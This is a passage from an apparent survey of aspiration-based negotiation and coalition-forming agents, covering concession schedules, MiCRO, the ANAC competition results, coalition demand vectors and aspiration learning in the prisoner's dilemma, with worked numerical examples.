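Economists can also model aspirations while assuming that agents maximise. *Aspirational Bargaining* (Smith and Stacchetti, 2005) defines an agent's aspiration as the payoff it can correctly expect from the rest of the negotiation. Two impatient agents divide a pie, as in Rubinstein's model, but either can make an offer at any moment instead of waiting for a turn. The other must accept or reject it at once. In an aspirational equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best response at every point and depends on the history of the negotiation only through the two current aspirations.

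An offer changes what the other side expects. In an example from Smith and Stacchetti, if one agent expects a share v of the pie, the other expects (1 − v)/(1 + v). Suppose agent 2 expects 50 out of 100, so that agent 1 expects 33. They expect to lose the remaining 17 through delay. If agent 1 offers 60 and agent 2 accepts, agent 1 gets 40. If agent 2 refuses, its aspiration rises to 60 and agent 1's falls to 25. The offer therefore gives agent 1 an expected 33, the same as before, if agent 2 accepts with a probability of about 0.56.

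Agent 2 gains from receiving the offer whether or not it accepts, so each agent would rather wait for the other to make one. This explains why agreement can take time even when both sides know everything relevant, and it makes proposing a disadvantage. In Rubinstein's model, agents agree immediately and the proposer has the advantage. Smith and Stacchetti argue that a more impatient agent can expect a larger share, because the equilibrium requires the other agent to make offers sooner, which puts that other agent at a disadvantage more often. This conclusion is tentative because the model has many equilibria and does not determine the agents' initial aspirations.

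Smith and Stacchetti find support for their model in experiments with buyers and sellers that Sidney Siegel and Lawrence Fouraker published in 1960. Siegel and Fouraker suggested that a bargainer's strength might come partly from its level of aspiration. In their experiments, offers raised the other side's aspirations, as the model predicts. That result fits a satisficer equally well, since a generous offer is evidence that more is available. However, a satisficer can hold out for 60 when 60 is unobtainable, and it finds out by failing. An agent in an aspirational equilibrium does not make this mistake, but it needs the same common knowledge as any other maximiser.

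### Conceding by the clock

Most programmed negotiators use a simpler rule. Their designers give them a single score for each possible deal, a deadline and a formula that lowers the target as the deadline approaches. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (1998), set out a family of such rules for software agents that buy services from one another. A common version is

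target(t) = max − (max − floor)(t/T)^(1/b),

where t is the current round, T is the last round, max is the opening demand and floor is the least the agent will take. The exponent depends on b, which controls the shape of the decline. The table shows a seller that starts at 100, has a floor of 40 and must finish by round 10.

| Round | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
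| 2 | 98 | 88 | 73 |
| 5 | 85 | 70 | 58 |
| 8 | 62 | 52 | 46 |
| 9 | 51 | 46 | 43 |
| 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

When b is 1, the seller concedes the same amount in every round. Researchers call a schedule with b below 1 Boulware, after a General Electric executive known for making one offer and refusing to change it. They call a schedule with b above 1 a conceder. *Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains* (2016) adds an extreme case called sit-and-wait, in which an agent concedes nothing until the deadline, as a monopolist might.

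Conceding later gets a better price from a counterpart that follows its own schedule. Suppose a buyer starts at 20 and raises its offer to 80 by round 10. If both sides concede steadily, they meet at 60, two thirds of the way through. If the seller concedes later, with b = 0.5, they meet between 65 and 66, about three quarters of the way through. If the buyer also switches to b = 0.5, they meet at 60 again, but even later. When neither side loses anything by waiting, each has a reason to concede more slowly than the other. *AAPPeC* (2015), which designs an agent to sell consumers' personal data for them, cites a 2008 result that the best strategy for such an agent is to concede nothing until the deadline, whatever schedule the other side follows. If both agents do this, any agreement has to wait until the deadline.

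Unlike aspiration adaptation, the rule has only one quantity to adjust, the target, which can only fall. An agent that receives a surprisingly good offer accepts it without concluding that it should have aimed higher. There can be good reasons not to raise a demand, though. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) notes that in freight brokerage, where neither side knows the other's limit, people read a withdrawn offer as bad faith.

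### When the other side knows the schedule

A counterpart that knows the schedule has no reason to concede. A buyer that values the goods at 80 can refuse every offer until round 10 and then pay 40, the seller's floor. The seller gets the same price as if it had no bargaining power.

The buyer's impatience gives the seller only limited protection. Suppose the buyer's gain shrinks by 10 percent with each round. Against the Boulware seller with b = 0.5, buying is worth about 8 to the buyer in round 8, 11 in round 9 and 14 in round 10, so the buyer still waits until round 10 for the floor price. Against the conceder with b = 2, the buyer's best choice is round 8, at a price of 46. The Boulware schedule looks tougher but does worse against an informed buyer because its largest price cuts come at the end.

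One defence is to concede only when the other side does. Faratin and colleagues' framework already included tactics that imitate the counterpart's concessions. Dave de Jonge's MiCRO strategy, introduced in 2022, applies the idea with a few simple rules, which *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) describes. The agent lists every possible deal from best to worst for itself. On its turn, it proposes the next deal on the list if it has made no more distinct offers than the other side. Otherwise it repeats an old offer. It accepts any offer at least as good for itself as the worst one it is currently willing to make, and it never proposes or accepts a deal worse than its fallback.

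If a buyer keeps repeating an offer of 20, a MiCRO seller with a price list of 100, 95, 90 and so on drops to 95 and stops. A buyer who knows the rule therefore gains nothing by waiting. But the seller's owner can no longer tell in advance what price the agent will accept in round 8, because that depends on the buyer. The two sides may also miss a deal that both would have preferred to no deal. And because the agent counts new offers without measuring their worth, a counterpart with many similar deals to propose can win real concessions in return for trivial ones.

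Imitation is harder with three agents, because each agent has to decide which opponent to imitate. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues have the agent match the opponent that has made the fewest new offers. If it matched the one that had made the most, two such agents facing a stubborn third would keep responding to each other and might drift towards a deal that is excellent for the third. Matching the slowest opponent can cause a deadlock in which one agent keeps accepting an offer that another keeps refusing, and nobody proposes anything new. Counting an acceptance as a concession solves this problem.

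Another defence is to make the schedule harder to predict. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) built an agent called OPT2 that calculates the offer with the highest expected value, then picks at random from a range of slightly lower demands. The range includes only offers that the agent estimates would reduce the expected value by at most 5 percent. Because the choice is random, an observer who can predict the range still can't predict the exact offer.

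Small random price changes don't help much if the counterpart knows where the schedule ends. The seller above could vary every price by a few points and the buyer would still wait for 40. To make waiting risky, the seller must be willing to walk away. A patient buyer facing the b = 0.5 schedule would accept 51 in round 9 only if it saw at least a 29 percent chance that the seller would leave before round 10. A seller that leaves this often will lose many deals with buyers that don't know about the threat or don't believe it.

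Some agents instead adapt their concession curve to the opponent. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession* describes a method that classifies the opponent's concessions as speeding up, slowing down or steady, and adjusts the agent's curve accordingly. This can stop an opponent from exploiting a fixed curve, but an observer now needs the agent's model of the opponent, as well as the formula, to predict the agent's next offer.

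### Competitions between programmed negotiators

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has compared such designs every year since 2010. MiCRO came ninth of 19 in 2022 and second of 15 in 2023, although it learns nothing about its opponents. A later analysis of the 2022 entries found that MiCRO formed the best equilibrium among them, meaning that agents using it had little to gain by switching to another entry. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues report that their three-agent version of MiCRO outperformed the winners of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 competitions. MiCRO's creators see these results mainly as a sign that the competition's standard problems are too easy, and they don't recommend MiCRO for practical use.

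Time-dependent concession also remains competitive when an agent learns how fast to concede. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) describes a league in which an agent negotiated with several opponents in turn and its score depended on the combination of deals. A job hunter, for instance, talks to several employers but benefits only from the best offer. SAC Agent, which tied for first place with RUFL, followed a time-dependent schedule and used reinforcement learning to set the rate of concession. It ignored possible later deals, while RUFL searched a tree of them.

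The 2025 competition also had a supply-chain league, in which agents ran factories and bargained with many suppliers and customers at once. For the second year in a row, the winners relied more on rules of thumb for the particular market than on elaborate models of their opponents. Three new agents tied for first place in the simpler track. One of them, Rchan, adjusted its aspirations to estimates of the market, while another aimed for a proportional split of the gains to reach agreement quickly. The three agents' scores differed by less than 0.001, and the previous year's winner scored slightly higher than all of them, so the results don't show that aspiration adjustment works better than the alternatives.

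These contests reward an agent's own gains, and recently they have rewarded concealment too. Under the rules of ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), each agent estimates the other's preferences, and the two split an extra point in proportion to the accuracy of their estimates. If agent A's estimate scores 0.9 and agent B's scores 0.6, A gets 0.6 of the point and B gets 0.4. The deal itself is worth at most 1 to each agent, so designers have a strong incentive to make their agents' preferences hard to estimate. An owner who wants other parties to trust the agent may want its preferences to be easy to estimate.

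De Avila-Armenta and colleagues ran a tournament that shows how much the surrounding market matters. Nine kinds of agent negotiated freight prices, both as carriers selling transport and as shippers buying it. Every shipper bargained with every carrier at the same time, and a matching procedure then chose among the agreed deals, giving priority to cheap carriers and to shippers that paid well. The table shows some of the results when there were as many carriers as shippers.

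| Agent | Matched as carrier | Average margin as carrier | Average profit as shipper |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, a rule-based agent with a falling threshold | 93% | −$46 | $1,094 |
| OPT2, which optimises and randomises | 80% | $84 | $1,056 |
| ML2, which learned to imitate OPT2 | 79% | $99 | $1,039 |

The margin is the price minus the route's average price, so R found work more often than the others by charging low prices. As a shipper it did about as well as most of its rivals. Its weakness as a carrier is little evidence about Boulware schedules, because R is really a conceder. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues describe its threshold as falling slowly at first, but by their formula it falls fastest at the start, and three quarters of its total fall comes in the first half of the negotiation. The tournament also can't show whether OPT2's randomising protected it, because none of the agents learned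 from one negotiation to the next.

### Do people and their programs adapt aspirations?

Rosenfeld and Kraus tested whether aspiration adaptation describes how people search and bargain, and how they program agents to do it for them. In their simplest task, people had to buy a television. Prices averaged 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, and every shop visit cost 15. The best strategy is to buy at the first shop with a price below 789, no matter how many shops remain.

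Rosenfeld and Kraus asked 53 people to describe their shopping strategy in words and had five judges classify the answers. On average, the judges found that about 28 people aimed for a certain price but settled for the cheapest so far if they hadn't found it after a certain number of shops. Most of the others used only a price limit or only a number of shops. When 41 students programmed agents for the same task, about 29 of the agents combined price and number of shops in this way. The agents paid an average total of about 830, compared with 790 for the best strategy. Students told to get the best possible result did no better than those told to copy their own habits.

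A harder task was to set the price and quality of a monopolist's product over 50 periods. The judges found elements of aspiration adaptation in about 15 of 20 written strategies and 42 of 57 programs. On average, the programs earned over 30 percent less than the optimum. The judges' criteria were generous, since they counted a program that searched for a good price and then set quality by a fixed formula as showing aspiration adaptation. Few programs retreated from a level they had set. The television strategy is good evidence for satisficing with a falling aspiration but weaker evidence for Selten's full theory, because the buyer really has only one goal, to minimise the total cost.

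The results of the negotiation experiments are closer to the theory. In one experiment, an employer and a job candidate bargained over six issues, including salary, hours and a company car. In the other, people representing England and Zimbabwe bargained over five issues in a tobacco treaty. When people revised an offer, they typically asked for more on one issue and gave way on another, averaging 1.3 to 1.4 issues in each direction. Two existing negotiation programs, QO and KB, behaved similarly. People's order of urgency also differed from the official scoring. The size of the tobacco fund accounted for half of the score, but people changed their demands on other issues more often.

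Rosenfeld and Kraus (2011), in *Using Aspiration Adaptation Theory to Improve Learning*, used software instead of judges. For the television task, it detected the combined price-and-shops strategy in the actual purchases of 30 of 41 people, and none of the 41 followed the optimal rule. Rosenfeld and Kraus then tried to predict each person's next offer in 47 job negotiations and 56 tobacco negotiations. The table gives the percentage of issues on which each method predicted the right value.

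| Method | Job | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most common value | 63.6 | 53.5 |
| Equilibrium, first version | 59.6 | 45.6 |
| Equilibrium, second version | 39.5 | 43.1 |
| Decision tree | 69.8 | 56.0 |
| Decision tree with aspiration data | 74.5 | 62.8 |

The two equilibrium versions differ in who makes the last offer, and both do worse than guessing the most common value. The decision tree, a standard learning method, used the previous offer and the round number. Adding aspiration data improved its predictions by 5 to 7 percentage points. These data only recorded whether people usually changed a given issue at that stage of the negotiation, so the improvement shows that people tend to take up issues in a similar order, not that they set and adjust aspiration levels as Selten described.

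People's agreements also scored much lower than the equilibrium ones, averaging 453 against 569 in the job negotiation and 327 against 817 in the tobacco negotiation. But an agent that followed the equilibrium might not have done better. In earlier work cited by Rosenfeld and Kraus, equilibrium agents often failed to reach agreement with people, who became frustrated when the agent kept repeating the same offer. Resembling people more closely did not help either. QO was more like people than KB was in which issues it chose to change, but KB made about twice as many offers and reached better agreements.

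## How individual demands settle into coalitions

Whether an agent's aspiration level is realistic depends on what its possible partners want. In the unequal game, agent 3 can get 60 if agent 2 wants only 40, but not if agents 1 and 2 both want 50. When one agent raises its aspiration level, it can put another agent's out of reach. Researchers who take the aspiration approach to coalition games study which combinations of aspiration levels are compatible and how agents arrive at them. They usually call these levels demands, because each agent states its level to the others and joins any coalition that meets it.

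### Demands that fit together

Let x be a list of demands, one per agent, and let x(S) be the sum of the demands made by the members of coalition S. The list is an aspiration vector if

- x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S, and
- every agent belongs to some coalition S with x(S) ≤ v(S).

The first condition means that no coalition has anything left over after paying its members, so no agent could ask for more and still find partners. The second means that every agent belongs to at least one coalition that can pay all its members' demands, which add up to exactly what the coalition earns. An agent alone also counts as a coalition, so no agent in an aspiration vector demands less than its fallback. Elaine Bennett called these lists aspirations in 1983. Wulf Albers and Reinhard Selten had earlier called them semi-stable demand vectors.

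In the unequal game, (30, 30, 30) is not an aspiration vector, because agents 2 and 3 together ask for 60 and could earn 100. (50, 50, 60) is not one either, because no coalition can meet its members' demands. (20, 40, 60) satisfies both conditions. The whole group can't meet these demands, but it doesn't have to, because an aspiration vector lists what each agent demands and doesn't divide the group's value. A core division is an aspiration vector that the whole group can meet, so aspiration vectors can exist even when the core is empty.

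The unequal game has many aspiration vectors. Starting from (20, 40, 60), lowering one agent's demand and raising the other two by the same amount gives another aspiration vector, as long as no demand falls below zero. This method produces all of them. For instance, lowering agent 2's demand by 10 gives (30, 30, 70). Agent 2 can still make a deal with either of the others, but agents 1 and 3 now demand a total of 100 and could earn only 80 together.

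### Who depends on whom

At (30, 30, 70), agents 1 and 3 both need agent 2 to get their demands, but agent 2 can choose between them. Theorists use this kind of dependence to distinguish plausible aspiration vectors from implausible ones. One agent depends on another if every coalition that can meet the first agent's demand includes the second. An aspiration vector is partnered if dependence is always mutual, and separating if no agent depends on any other.

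Let Cᵢ be the set of coalitions that include agent i and can meet their members' demands. The demand vector is partnered if Cⱼ is contained in Cᵢ whenever Cᵢ is contained in Cⱼ. It is separating if, for any two agents i and j, neither Cᵢ nor Cⱼ is contained in the other.

| Demands in the unequal game | Coalitions that can pay | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| (20, 40, 60) | 1 and 2; 1 and 3; 2 and 3 | None |
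| (30, 30, 70) | 1 and 2; 2 and 3 | Agents 1 and 3 depend on agent 2 |
| (50, 70, 30) | 1 and 3; 2 and 3 | Agents 1 and 2 depend on agent 3 |

Only (20, 40, 60) is separating. A vector can be partnered without being separating. For example, if the whole group can earn 130, no smaller coalition can meet the demands in the core division (25, 45, 60), so everyone depends on everyone else.

With three agents and an empty core, finding the separating vector takes one line of algebra. All three pairs must be able to pay exactly, so x₁ + x₂ = v(12), x₁ + x₃ = v(13) and x₂ + x₃ = v(23). Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives

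x₁ = (v(12) + v(13) − v(23))/2,

and the other two demands follow in the same way. In the unequal game, agent 1's demand is (60 + 80 − 100)/2 = 20.

### Adjusting one demand at a time

Montero and Possajennikov (2023), in *"Greedy" demand adjustment in cooperative games*, describe a simple way for agents to reach an aspiration vector. In each period, a randomly chosen agent looks at every coalition it could join, subtracts the other members' demands from the coalition's value, and sets its own demand equal to the largest remainder. The coalition with that remainder forms for that period only. The process is greedy because the agent takes everything its partners' demands leave.

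Suppose all three agents in the unequal game start by demanding 30 and agent 3 moves first. It could get 50 with agent 1, 70 with agent 2, or 40 in the whole group, so it raises its demand to 70. Agent 1 could now get 30 from agent 2 but only 10 from agent 3, so it stays at 30. Agent 2 can get 30 from either partner and also stays, so the process stops at (30, 30, 70).

The final demands depend on the order in which the agents move. If agents 1 and 2 both move before agent 3, each demands what would be left for it after meeting agent 3's demand, and the process stops at (50, 70, 30). If agent 2 moves first and agent 3 second, agent 2 later has to lower its demand, and the demands settle at (30, 50, 50). When every agent is equally likely to move, agent 3's demand ends up at 70 with probability 1/2, at 30 with probability 1/3 and at 50 with probability 1/6, even though agent 3 is the most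 valuable partner in all three cases.

Zame, Maschler and Bennett (1998), in *A Demand Adjustment Process*, had studied a more general version, in which an agent raises its demand if some coalition could pay more and lowers it if none can pay it. Such processes converge to aspiration vectors. Montero and Possajennikov explain that from any starting point, some sequence of moves leads to an aspiration vector, and a sequence with positive probability will eventually occur. Once the agents reach an aspiration vector, none has a reason to change its demand.

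A more direct argument also shows that demands settle under the greedy rule. When an agent moves, it demands whatever its best coalition has left after the other members' demands, so none of its coalitions then has a surplus. Later moves can't create one, because every agent follows the same rule. Once everyone has had a turn, demands can therefore only fall. An agent lowers its demand only if no coalition can meet it, and stops at the level that one can meet exactly. The members of that coalition then have no reason to change their demands again, so all demands have settled by the time everyone has had another turn.

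The argument requires agents to move one at a time. If all three agents in the majority game start with demands of zero and adjust them simultaneously, each sees that it could get 100 and demands it. No coalition can meet these demands, so all three drop back to zero and the cycle repeats.

### What occasional over-demanding changes

At (30, 30, 70), agent 2 is asking for less than it could get. The economist John Cross argued in 1967 that an agent in this position is a sought-after partner and should be able to raise its demand. The greedy rule doesn't allow this, because agent 2 considers only the current demands, at which nobody will give it more. Montero and Possajennikov therefore let the agent that moves depart from the rule with a small probability ε and pick some other demand, nearly always a higher one.

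Suppose agent 2 asks for 40. If it also gets the next turn, no partner can meet that demand, so it returns to 30. But if agent 1 moves first, it can get only 20 with agent 2 and 10 with agent 3, so it lowers its demand to 20. Agent 2's demand of 40 can now be met. When agent 3's turn comes, it lowers its demand to 60, and the demands reach (20, 40, 60). The demands end up the same if agent 3 moves before agent 1. If each agent is equally likely to move next, agent 2's attempt succeeds two times in three.

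Agent 2 can also demand too much. If it asks for 50 and agent 1 responds first, agent 1 lowers its demand to 10 and the demands settle at (10, 50, 70). Both other agents now need agent 1, so it can raise its demand.

At (20, 40, 60), by contrast, an agent gains nothing by asking for more. If agent 3 asks for 70, agents 1 and 2 can still form a coalition that gives them 20 and 40, so neither lowers its demand, and agent 3 returns to 60 on its next turn. Two agents would have to over-demand in quick succession to upset the separating vector. If agent 1 asks for 30 while agent 3 is still asking for 70, agent 2 has no partner at 40 and has to lower its demand to 30.

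In the unequal game, a single departure is enough to move the process from any other aspiration vector to the separating vector, but leaving the separating vector takes at least two departures, or one departure to a lower demand, which is much rarer. As ε shrinks, the process therefore spends almost all of its time at (20, 40, 60), which game theorists call a stochastically stable state. Montero and Possajennikov prove that the separating vector is the only stochastically stable one in every superadditive three-agent game with an empty core.

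The result depends heavily on which mistakes are common. The assumption is that a departure is upward with probability 1 − ε and can be downward only with probability ε, because agents experiment in the hope of getting more. If agent 3 instead lowers its demand to 50 by mistake, agents 1 and 2 can both raise their demands before it recovers, and the process may settle at (30, 50, 50). Agents that ask for too little as often as too much could drift among many aspiration vectors.

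### When the whole group can pay

If v(123) rises to 130, the demands (20, 40, 60) leave 10 unclaimed. Whichever agent moves next joins the whole group and claims the 10. If that is agent 1, the demands become (30, 40, 60), which is a core division. The vector (30, 30, 70), where the process stopped before, is now also in the core because the whole group can meet those demands. Agent 2 can still raise its demand to 40, but if one of the others then lowers its demand by 10, all three demands can be met again.

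The basic process can also stop outside the core. From (30, 30, 30), if agents 1 and 2 move before agent 3, it stops at (50, 70, 30), which totals 150. Agent 3 is again demanding less than it could get. If it asks for 60, the others have to lower their demands, and the result is either (20, 50, 60) or (30, 40, 60), both in the core. Montero and Possajennikov show that when a superadditive three-agent game has a non-empty core, occasional over-demanding selects the core but no particular division within it. In this game, agent 1 could end up with anything from 10 to 30. In Okada's model, the equilibrium for very patient maximisers gives only (30, 50, 50).

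In convex games, the greedy rule leads to the core without over-demanding. A game is convex if an agent always adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it. Augustine and colleagues' result for team-switching agents assumes the reverse. With the pair values of the unequal game, convexity requires v(123) to be at least 180.

To see why this is enough, suppose agent 3 could get its demand from either partner. Then x₁ + x₃ = 80 and x₂ + x₃ = 100. Adding these and subtracting x₃ once gives a total demand of 180 − x₃, which the whole group can meet. Similar sums work for the other agents. In a convex game, the whole group can meet any demands that smaller coalitions can meet, so every aspiration vector is in the core.

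### Larger groups and being left out

With more than three agents, the greedy process may never reach the core, even when agents over-demand. Suppose two agents own one right glove each, three agents own one left glove each, and a matching pair sells for 100. The core gives 100 to each owner of a right glove and nothing to the others, because there is always a spare left glove. But demands can stay at 60 for right gloves and 40 for left ones. Every agent then has at least two possible partners, so the demand vector is separating, and a single over-demand cannot permanently change it.

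Only two left gloves can sell at a time. A greedy agent ignores how likely it is to find a partner and lowers its demand only when no coalition could meet it. A third owner who considered those odds would presumably lower its demand after missing a few sales. Montero and Possajennikov describe the greedy behavior as a degree of optimism but don't claim that people literally behave this way.

*Distributed Learning Dynamics for Coalitional Games* (Hamed and Shamma, 2023) describes a process in which being left out does affect an agent's demand. Coalitions last until a member joins another one. An agent picked at random proposes a randomly chosen coalition and asks the other members for their current demands. If the coalition can meet those demands and still give the proposer one small step more than its own current demand, it forms, the proposer's demand rises by that step, and the members'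 old coalitions break up. If the proposal fails and the proposer has no partners, its demand falls by one step, though never below its fallback.

In the glove market, the owner without a partner keeps lowering its demand, which gives the right-glove owners a better alternative. Hamed and Shamma prove that if a stable arrangement exists and the demand step is small enough to represent one, the process reaches one with probability one. This also holds when putting everyone in one group would reduce the total value, in which case the agents end up in a partition with the highest possible total.

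If the core is empty, this process never settles. Suppose agents 1 and 2 in the majority game have paired up at 50 each, agent 3 also wants 50, and the step is 1. Agent 3's first proposal fails, so it lowers its demand to 49. It can then propose to agent 1, take 50 for itself and leave agent 2 alone. Agent 2 then starts the same sequence. The greedy process settles in this game only because its agents ignore their chances of being left out.

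The separating condition can become loose in a larger group, such as a parliament. Montero and Possajennikov take the seven parties that won seats in Germany's 2021 federal election. A coalition has a majority of seats if it has at least four votes in a smaller game where the SPD and the CDU/CSU have two votes each, the Greens, the FDP and the AfD have one each, and the two smallest parties have none. If the parties bargain over 100, a large party's demand in a separating vector can be anything from 50 to 100, and each of the three middle parties demands half of what remains after that demand. Both (50, 50, 25, 25, 25) and (80, 80, 10, 10, 10) are separating.

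The answer is more precise when the small parties can win without the large ones. With one party of two votes, three parties of one vote and three votes needed to win, the only separating vector gives about 67 to the large party and 33 to each small one. Occasional over-demanding selects this vector, so demands are proportional to voting weight. Morelli and Montero, in *The Demand Bargaining Set*, propose a different test of stability that gives proportional demands for a wider class of voting games. In the German example, it gives 50 to a large party and 25 to a middle one.

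### Equal splits without a proposer's advantage

In the majority game, the separating vector is (50, 50, 50), so whichever pair forms splits the money equally, instead of 70 to 30 as in Baron and Ferejohn's model with a discount factor of 0.9. If every pair is equally likely, each agent still gets a third of the money on average, but the two theories differ on how much of the money an agent must give up to win a partner.

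A maximiser accepts 30 because refusing might leave it out of the next deal. A greedy agent asks for 50 because another agent would give it 50, and it ignores the chance that this other agent will choose someone else. The proposer gains nothing from moving first, since it keeps only what its partner's demand leaves. Laboratory experiments can test which account is closer to how people bargain. In a mixed group, however, an agent that insists on 50 may do badly, because two maximisers that would accept much less have good reason to choose each other.

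In the unequal game, agents that look only at whether their own demands are met can also earn less in total than maximisers. At (20, 40, 60), each agent gets the same amount from either partner, so they have no reason to favour the pair that earns 100 over the pair that earns 60. If they break ties at random and move equally often, each pair forms a third of the time and the average total is 80, compared with about 90 for very patient maximisers.

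### Prices without partners

An aspiration vector therefore specifies the payoff each agent demands but not which agents will work together. At (20, 40, 60), any of the three pairs can form, and the remaining agent gets nothing even though two coalitions could have met its demand. An owner can't treat an agent's demand as a forecast of its earnings. If each pair forms a third of the time, agent 3 demands 60 but earns 40 on average.

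Agents that can divide their working time don't have this problem. If each agent gives half of its time to each partner, the three pairs earn 30, 40 and 50, which add up to the 120 that the agents demand. Gonzalez and Grabisch (2015) show in *Autonomous coalitions* that some list of demands can always be met in full if agents divide their time in the best way, even when the core is empty. But in many deals, such as forming a government, agents can't be in two coalitions at once.

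Gonzalez and Grabisch also find that a game with a non-empty core can't have both a single possible division and a single arrangement of coalitions that meets it. For example, if v(123) is 120, the core contains only (20, 40, 60). The whole group can meet these demands, but so can the three pairs by sharing time, or any mixture of the two.

### Seeing and trusting the demands

A greedy agent has to know every other agent's demand and the value of every coalition it could join. In a group of ten, it belongs to 512 possible coalitions, so each adjustment may involve 512 comparisons. Hamed and Shamma's process needs much less information, because a proposer sees only the demands of the agents it approaches and checks one coalition at a time. Under other rules, agents adjust using only their own payoffs.

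Both processes also treat the stated demands as true. At (30, 30, 70), agent 2 could claim that it won't accept less than 40 when it would accept 30. If it holds to the claim, the others have to adjust and agent 2 gains 10. The same bluff fails for any single agent at (20, 40, 60), because the other two can form a coalition without it. A separating vector thus gives some protection against exaggeration, but not against two agents that exaggerate together.

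An agent might also gain by first asking for too little. Agent 1 could demand 10 so that agent 3 chooses it over agent 2, then ask for 20 once agent 2 has gone elsewhere. Making demands binding prevents this but gives agents a reason to plan what to announce. In *A Demand Commitment Model of Coalition Bargaining*, Selten analyses maximisers that commit to demands for a time. In three-agent games like the unequal game, but in which the whole group cannot form, their best strategies lead to results close to those of cooperative theory.

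When agents choose their demands strategically, their shares of the budget can depend on the order in which they speak as well as on what they contribute. Massimo Morelli modeled parties that state their demands in turn and concluded that the members of a winning coalition share the budget in proportion to their voting weights, but Montero and Vidal-Puga give a counterexample.

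## When agents that learn from their own payoffs come to cooperate

An agent can adjust its aspiration level from its own payoffs alone, without seeing what others demand or receive. This suits agents that meet repeatedly, such as two firms that trade every week but never see each other's accounts. The agent repeats an action if the payoff was at least its aspiration level, and otherwise switches to another. It also moves its aspiration level part of the way towards its latest payoff.

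### Two learners in a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. After every round, each agent moves its aspiration level halfway to the payoff it just received.

Two agents that start by defecting, with aspiration levels of 2, get 1 each. This is less than they aspire to, so both switch to cooperation, and their levels fall to 1.5. They now get 3 each, which satisfies them, so they keep cooperating while their levels rise towards 3. If two defectors start with levels of 0.5, a payoff of 1 satisfies them. They keep defecting while their levels rise towards 1, and never learn that they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

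Aspiration levels between 1 and 3 favour cooperation because only mutual cooperation then satisfies both agents. Mutual defection disappoints both, and a lone cooperator is disappointed with its payoff of 0. As long as both levels stay in this range, the agents reach cooperation within two rounds. A lone cooperator switches to defection, and then both defectors switch to cooperation.

Levels that move too fast can leave this range. The table shows two agents that both start by defecting, one with a level of 2 and the other with 0.5. C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

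| Round | Agent 1's level | Agent 2's level | Actions | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | D, D | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.75 | C, D | 0, 5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.88 | D, D | 1, 1 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 1.94 | D, C | 5, 0 |
| 5 | 2.94 | 0.97 | D, D | 1, 1 |
| 6 | 1.97 | 0.98 | C, D | 0, 5 |

The actions repeat every four rounds, so the agents take turns exploiting each other forever and average 1.75 each. Whenever both defect, one of them is satisfied with a payoff of 1 because a recent payoff of 0 or a low starting level has kept its aspiration level below 1. If aspiration levels moved only a tenth of the way each round, the same two agents would cooperate from round 6 onwards.

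Against a permanent defector, a learner that starts by defecting with an aspiration level of 2 tries cooperation once, gets 0 and goes back to defecting. By then its aspiration level has fallen to 0.75, so it is satisfied with a payoff of 1 and stops experimenting. Against a partner that always cooperates, a cooperating learner with an aspiration level of 2 gets 3 and never discovers that defecting would give it 5. A maximiser that knew the partner's strategy would defect.

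### Slow adjustment and rare shocks

In *Evolving aspirations and cooperation*, Ray, Karandikar and colleagues (1998) proved the theorem that much of the later work builds on. Two agents repeatedly play the same game, each with two actions. An agent whose payoff falls below its aspiration level switches actions with a probability that depends on the size of the shortfall, and random shocks occasionally move the aspiration levels. If the levels adjust slowly enough and the shocks are rare enough, both agents eventually cooperate most of the time. The theorem covers the prisoner's dilemma and some games in which the agents mainly need to coordinate.

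Shocks can help agents that started with low aspirations reach cooperation. In a simplified example, suppose two agents are stuck in defection with aspirations of 1, and each aspiration moves a tenth of the way toward the agent's latest payoff every round. A shock then raises agent 1's aspiration to 1.5. Agent 1 tries cooperation and gets 0, while agent 2 gets 5. Agent 1 returns to defection, but agent 2's aspiration has risen to 1.4, so mutual defection now gives both agents less than they aspire to. They both switch to cooperation and keep cooperating.

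In this example, a single shock can move the agents from defection to cooperation but cannot permanently move them back. If agent 1's aspiration level jumps from 3 to 3.5 while both are cooperating, it tries defection, its partner follows the same rule and retaliates, and mutual defection then disappoints both. They return to cooperation, though agent 1 tries defection several more times before its level drops below 3. A downward shock changes neither cooperation nor defection, because a satisfied agent stays satisfied when its level falls.

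The speed of adjustment matters here too. If the levels moved halfway each round, the shock to the two defectors would only start the alternating pattern in the table. But when adjustment is slow, agents whose levels start far too high take a long time to settle, and the theorem gives no estimate of how long.

### More agents and more choices

Stimpson, Goodrich and Walters (2001), in *Satisficing and Learning Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, analysed a version of the model with deterministic updates and again found that cooperation emerges under a wide range of conditions. Stimpson and Goodrich (2003), in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, then extended it to any number of agents and more than two actions. Each agent has M units to divide between itself and a group project. With N agents, an agent that gives u units while the others give a total of w receives

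((1 − kN)u + w)/(NM(1 − k)),

where k, a number between 1/N and 1, measures how attractive it is to keep a unit. Everyone gets 1 if all give everything and 0 if nobody gives anything.

In one example, two agents have 10 units each and k is 0.6. An agent that gives nothing to a partner that gives everything gets 1.25, and the partner gets −0.25. A disappointed agent picks one of its 11 possible contributions at random. The aspiration levels start at 1.5 and 2 and move 1 percent of the way each round, so at first nothing satisfies either agent for long. Once both levels are just below 1, both agents are satisfied only if both contribute everything.

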